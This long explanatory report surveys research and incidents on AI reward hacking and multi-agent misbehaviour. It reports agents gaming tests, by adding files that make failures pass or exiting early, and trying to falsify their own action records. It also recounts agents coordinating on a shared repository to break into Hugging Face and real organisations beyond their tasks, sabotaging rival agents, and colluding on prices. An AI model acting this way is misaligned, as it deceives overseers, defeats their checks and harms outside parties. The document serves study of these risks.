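Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

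Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and tasks of this length are beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and they are well within it. If the evaluator discards the four cheating runs, the model has three successes in six, or 50%, which puts these tasks exactly at its horizon.

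Every way of scoring runs in which the model cheated can bias the results. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure records what happened but may understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids both problems but may leave an easier set of tasks if the model mostly cheats on the hard ones. The cheating that AISI reported in its cyber evaluations raises the same problem for tests of hacking ability.

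### Learned in training or found during a run

An exploit that an agent finds during a run is lost when the context is cleared, unless the harness saves it, but a tendency learned in training carries over into every later run. A new run with empty memory can distinguish the two if it continues long enough, since a tendency from training may appear only after several failures.

The best-known study of reward hacking during training is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic uses for its production models. The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Standard safety training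 on chat-style prompts made it behave well in similar chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks, the study does not show how often ordinary training would produce this misbehaviour.

Behaviour that a model finds during a run can also end up in its training data. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on its own highly rewarded attempts at a series of tasks that it could game. In two of the three repetitions that used attempts from runs with reflection, the trained model edited its own reward function in a later test that did not involve reflection, though very rarely. It never did so in the repetitions that used single attempts. The experiment was small, and its training data consisted of successful cheating, which would be only a small part of normal training data.

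Ordinary training for better code had a similar effect in *COBALT*. After training, R1-Distill 8B made 196 hacking errors in the test with swapped answers, up from 61, and Qwen3 8B made 855, up from 229. A model that writes more correct programs has more to spoil, but Qwen's success rate on normal problems rose only from 47% to 57%, probably too little to explain the difference. The share of Qwen's errors in which it wrote expected answers directly into its programs also rose, from 32% to 51%.

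*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) compared models with and without such training in small grid worlds described in text. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow squares in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps.

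Without any training on these worlds, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but it earned an average observed reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps. GPT-5-mini's behaviour therefore looks more like poor play than successful hacking. In another world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to take it. GPT-5-mini's observed reward there was 28.1 and its hidden reward 13.4, which is clearer evidence of a gap between the two. However, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and nobody had told them about the rule.

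The researchers then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored close to the minimum on both measures. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored about 22 on observed reward in Boat Race but close to 0 on hidden reward. They found the back-and-forth trick early and never tried a full lap, so the training had nothing better to reinforce. More detailed feedback on single steps did not help, and neither did prompts to explore, a longer history or a bonus for varied output. These results come from a few tiny worlds, and the 14-billion-parameter runs ended early, so they are weak evidence about training for real software work.

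EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning in this environment produced less hacking than the researchers expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to another. In separate experiments where models learned from examples, the GPT-OSS family carried hacks over much more readily.

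### Measured remedies

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on impossible coding tasks without retraining the model. The next table includes results from these tests. Its rows use different measures, so they show the size of each effect but can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Model | Measure | Without | With |
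|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles in the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Cheating on impossible tasks | 27% | 2% |
| Adding an optimised direction to the activations | Qwen3.5-27B | Cheating on impossible tasks | 27% | 0% |
| Subtracting task badness, 25% dose | Qwen3.6-27B | Cheating on one impossible task | 97% | 39% |
| Training with wrong tests included | Qwen3 8B | Hacking errors | 855 | 85 |
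| Training with wrong tests included | R1-Distill 8B | Hacking errors | 196 | 119 |

The written principles worked almost as well as the best change to the activations, and they are much easier to apply. Meek and colleagues expect the principles to be less reliable in long runs, where a summary may omit them. The harness could reinsert them after each summary, as with the company rules in Chen's experiments.

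Meek and colleagues also tried to change the activations only when necessary. Their method, called capping, measures how far the activations h point along a hacking direction v. If this amount, p, exceeds a threshold τ, the software removes the excess:

h → h − max(0, p − τ)v.

With a threshold of 5, capping lowers a value of 7 to 5 and leaves a value of 4 unchanged. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on solvable problems. With the optimised direction in the table, the share of solvable problems that the model completed rose from 75% to 82%, but this may be chance. Both methods need access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models do not have. The researchers tested only one model and used a language model to label the examples from which they built the directions.

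Including wrong tests in training helped Qwen3 8B keep correct programs when a test was wrong. After eight revisions in which some of the tests were wrong, 50.5% of its programs were correct, compared with 41.4% for the version trained without wrong tests. But it did slightly worse on a separate set of new coding problems, apparently because it had also become less likely to accept correct feedback.

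Developers can also discourage hacking during reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* compares penalising attempts that a monitor flags as suspected hacks with screening them out. Penalties reduced hacking more than screening at every level of monitor accuracy, but they also harmed coding ability more when the monitor was inaccurate. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

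In the same comparison, inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, gave only modest and variable protection against learning to hack. Anthropic's study reports a better result because it measured whether the hacking spread into broader misbehaviour. With the changed instructions it no longer did, although the model still learned to hack.

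## Unrequested attacks and strategies that spread between agents

In the reward hacking tests described so far, each case involved one model cheating in one run, and the damage stayed inside the test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cheated together on a test of hacking skill and, though nobody had asked them to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

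People often call such behaviour "emergent". On a strict definition, the word covers only behaviour that nobody specified and that did not appear in tests of single steps or single agents. Calling behaviour emergent does not explain it if training rewarded it, the instructions asked for it, or the configuration made it predictable.

### Impossible tasks and a shared repository

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a target program and a description of one vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. But the test's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the described vulnerability can't be used to break into the target program.

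*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Of the agents that later joined the attack, about 95% ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but every sandbox got its software packages from one internal repository, Artifactory. Agents stuck on impossible tasks searched it for help and found traces of other agents' activity. They could also create entries there that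 other agents could read.

OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory in this way before. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from this improvised message board to reach the internet. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation and the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

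The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI then fixed the flaw they had used and switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

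### A check that did not exist

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Its post started a new message board, where 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. One of them soon proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed it worked.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They treated even an agent that had only seen its calculated flag as "poisoned", because the flag now appeared in its transcript.

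No agent could correct this mistake from its own experience, because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Some agents partly got around this by arranging for information about the scorer to reach the message board after they had finished. One of these experiments revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain small tests of this.

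### Hundreds of agents on one project

On 9 July, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and then began assigning work to other agents. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

The agents developed rules for working together. They could veto a plan or ask others to hold off, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

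Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own score but give the others useful information. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned helping peers or the "collective". But several had already seen a calculated flag and expected to fail, so they had little to lose. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Having little to lose explains only some of the cooperation, because many agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit.

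The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the board made the agents more capable because they could use exploits that others had found. The formula for the worm's repeated attempts also works for a group of agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.2% chance of finding a way in (an invented figure), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91%. Only two or three agents on average would find a way in on their own, but with a shared board, one success could give all 1,200 access. The calculation also shows why testing agents singly could miss the danger, since an evaluator would have only an 18% chance of seeing even one success in 100 separate runs. The worm in the sealed network benefited from sharing in a similar way when its copies passed on the passwords they had found.

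### Three days in July

On 9 July, the board's founder suggested that a private dataset on Hugging Face might contain useful information. The next morning, another agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent found that a specially made dataset could cause a Hugging Face server to reveal files. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time. Agents divided the next steps among themselves, and a few acted as coordinators. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single compromised process to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers,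 which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

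Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July, a day after an alert about its own systems, and announced the link on 21 July.

### Why agents joined and which held back

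In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have regarded this as cheating. The later investigation supports only part of this. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. It identified information about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

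Agents' reasoning also shows they knew the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the uploads of malicious datasets as an attack and decided to stay away entirely. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and complied when another agent vetoed this as social engineering. The agent that vetoed the email had also posted the exposed credentials and found the first way into Hugging Face's files.

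More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. The share that refused on principle is unknown, because some of the others may have been busy or about to run out of budget. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, but none of these agents did. Some had no obvious way to do so, and OpenAI could provide one more easily than it could change a model's inclinations.

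### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose which dates they investigated and agreed the seven questions with them. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could not run the internal model. OpenAI could redact their report, although they say they know of no unmarked redaction that affected their conclusions. They took no payment but received free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000.

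Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Misunderstandings also persisted. A note in their report says that until the third visit they mistook the name of the main coordinating agent for the name of a project phase.

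The message counts are more reliable than the account of motives because the counts come mostly from matching patterns in the board's records. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimate that their transcripts contain a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

### Which parts were emergent?

OpenAI calls the May message board "emergent", which is reasonable for its first appearance because nobody designed it. The word fits less well by July. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and some of that training happened while agents could use the earlier board. If messages on the board helped agents earn rewards, training may have reinforced their use. Before the July run began, OpenAI's staff had also seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over Artifactory.

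Ordinary causes are also enough to explain the attempts to cheat. Models in *ImpossibleBench* often cheated when no honest attempt could succeed, and a large share of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible. The agents also had large budgets and a shared repository, and their task was to hack something.

The word fits the organisation of the attack better. Nothing in the instructions or software directed agents to appoint coordinators, sign messages or give up their own chance of success, and no one could have observed these behaviours in a single run. But training in collaboration may explain much of this as well. One OpenAI researcher suggested that such training may have led agents to treat requests on the board as instructions, but the investigation didn't cover that question. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so joining in didn't require the internal model's exact training, though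 it's unclear whether they would have built such a board themselves.

OpenAI could settle part of this by giving the same tasks to versions of the model with and without collaboration training, and varying whether the agents can reach each other.

### Unrequested attacks by single agents

A single agent can also carry out an unrequested attack. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulated pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

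Calling this result "emergent" adds little, because a single agent produced it and a test of single agents revealed it. The setting offered a forbidden route and removed some of the usual barriers, which helps explain why the attacks occurred at all, but not why one model attacked more than four times as often as the other. That difference more likely reflects the models' abilities, their training, or both. The rate of completed attacks doesn't distinguish a model that tries the forbidden route more often from a more capable one that tries no more often but succeeds more.

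Configuration played a larger part in three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July than in the OpenAI case, where the agents had to defeat several controls to get out. During misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into the systems of three real organisations. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration explains how the tests reached real victims, but an evaluator who relies on a model to detect such a mistake is using the model as a safety barrier, and the models failed in that role in these cases.

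### How researchers made an agent that cheats

The Hugging Face incident had no control group, so it cannot show how readily one agent's cheating spreads to another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. No attacker plants anything in their experiment.

The researchers first created two "source" agents from the small open models Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained each model on artificial documents that included facts about how software tests work and where they can fail. After ordinary instruction training, they used reinforcement learning to train the models on 1,461 hard programming problems. The tests had known weaknesses, and a program earned the main reward if it passed them, whether or not it solved the problem. The prompt at this stage did not mention cheating, but both models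 learned to cheat. The Qwen agent usually added a file that made the test software report failures as passes. The Gemma agent usually ended the test program before it could record a failure.

A program counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak tests, and failed a stricter set. A person checked 400 programs that met these conditions and agreed that every one was a hack. The measure misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program.

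### What the receiving agents saw

The researchers then gave other models, which they had not trained to cheat, between three and ten programs from a source agent. These programs were for different problems than the receiving agent's, and all had passed the weak tests. The table shows how often the receiving agent's own program was a confirmed hack. In the last column, the agent had ten examples from the Qwen source, had failed its first attempt, and could revise its program after reading the error report.

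| Receiving model | Qwen source, 3 examples | Qwen source, 10 examples | Gemma source, 10 examples | After a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
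| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

A small open model can therefore lead a much stronger commercial one to cheat. But the high rates for the Qwen source may partly reflect innocent copying, because its extra file looks like ordinary test setup that a programmer might reuse. The Gemma agent's trick, which has no obvious purpose in a solution, spread much less.

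GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed, it produced at least one hack about a quarter of the time. A single-attempt test would have missed this, as such tests did in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. The last column covers only problems where the first attempt failed, so it probably includes few cases for the strongest models. The results for GPT-5.5 also varied considerably between repetitions.

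Cheating also spread through plans. When the Qwen source wrote a plan instead of code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B produced a hack on 12.9% of problems in a single attempt. It had never copied a hack from the same source's code on its first attempt. The rate rose to 37.2% when both agents could revise their work after seeing test results. With an ordinary planner, the rate was zero. Coding agents are normally meant to carry out the plans they receive, so producing these hacks is close to following an instruction. This fits Lupinacci and colleagues' finding that models often obey requests from other agents.

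### When the trick dies out and when it grows

Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent saw only programs from the agent before it. The source took part only in the first step. Whether the trick survives without it depends on

R = kθ / u,

where k is the number of example programs each agent sees, θ is the chance that the agent cheats when exactly one of them is a hack, and u is the chance that it solves the problem when none are. If hacks are rare, their share among passing programs grows at the next step when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

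Suppose 1% of the passing programs are hacks and each agent sees five of the programs, so about 5% of agents see a hack. If a tenth of these agents copy it, 0.5% of attempts will be new hacks. When agents honestly solve 80% of the problems, hacks make up about 0.6% of the next set of passing programs, and the trick dies out. When they solve 30%, the share rises to about 1.7%. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but hard problems produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks.

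The chains broadly behaved this way. Across all the problems, honest solutions tended to dilute the hacks, but on hard problems the trick often persisted. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with the Gemma source, the trick became more common at later steps. The programs also increasingly contained comments justifying it, and these comments became more persuasive. The researchers estimate that R was above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when such comments were present.

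The later versions spread more easily. In cases where its first attempt had failed, Qwen3-235B produced a hack 16.1% of the time when shown ten examples from the original Gemma source, and 79.1% of the time when shown ten from the sixth step of a Gemini chain. Nobody asked the agents to make the hacks more convincing. One plausible reason is that agents copy a program with a good excuse more often than one without, so such programs make up more of what the next agent sees.

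The improving excuses can fairly be called emergent, but the cheating itself came from training that the researchers designed. It spread because they showed other agents programs that had passed the tests. Source agents that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning spread almost no hacks. A Gemma agent that had been prompted to cheat spread hacks about as well as the specially trained one. The effect on the receiving agent therefore depends on the code it sees, regardless of why the source agent cheated.

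This suggests fairly ordinary defences. A separate agent that reviewed each program blocked most of the hacks, though even the best reviewers rejected some legitimate solutions. Most reviewers did worse when they could see that a program had passed the weak tests. When an agent combined several candidate programs into one, the final program almost never contained a hack if at least one ordinary agent had also passed. All these results come from Python problems and three known tricks, and the review experiments used only the Qwen planner.

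### Agents that agree too easily

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic describes several experiments on groups of agents it had not trained to misbehave. One roughly tests whether sharing makes agents more capable. Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities while generating 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 while generating 6.5 million tokens.

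The group's apparent threefold advantage per token includes discoveries in parts of the code that the separate agents had not searched, which made up about half of the group's total. Within the parts that both searched, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the claim that communication improves agents' results, at least on a task that agents can easily divide. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, each step depended on the last, so an agent could continue from a point it might never have reached alone.

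Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In another, agents that had no way to coordinate had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 out of 2.4 million. Each agent's choice would have been reasonable if it were the only agent, but because many agents made the same choice, they blocked one another. Anyone who knew how one agent behaved and how many agents there were could have predicted this, so "emergent" is too strong a word for it.

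Price-fixing is similar. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. If two sellers buy at 10, charge 14 and share ten customers equally, each earns 20 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13 wins all ten customers and earns 30 once, but if a price war follows, both soon earn almost nothing. Colluding earns more over many rounds, so the goal and the repeated game explain most of the result. The agents needed no special tendency to conspire, although their goal also did not require them to obey competition law.

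### Three agents with contradictory orders

Of Anthropic's experiments, the one with the most hostile behavior resembled something the company had seen in real use. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert the same program, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they began to treat each other as deliberate obstacles. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

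Each model had 120 runs in this scenario. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had recognised that their orders conflicted and asked for a person to decide. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Judging by the final outcome alone makes the newer models look somewhat better than they were, because in some runs Mythos 5 locked the other agents out before making peace.

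The orders guaranteed a conflict, since the program could not end up in three languages. But they did not require sabotage, and they cannot fully explain it, because models given the same orders had different outcomes. A test with one agent would not have revealed the sabotage, because there would have been no rival to attack. The sabotage therefore meets the strict definition of "emergent", but the conflict does not.

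The clearest case comes from a less dramatic experiment, in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined with the others', showed which option was better. An agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 attempts, and groups running on other models in between 17% and 36%. Groups of people make the same mistake, because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Nobody trained or told the agents to ignore each other's information, and a test of one fully informed agent would have found almost nothing wrong.
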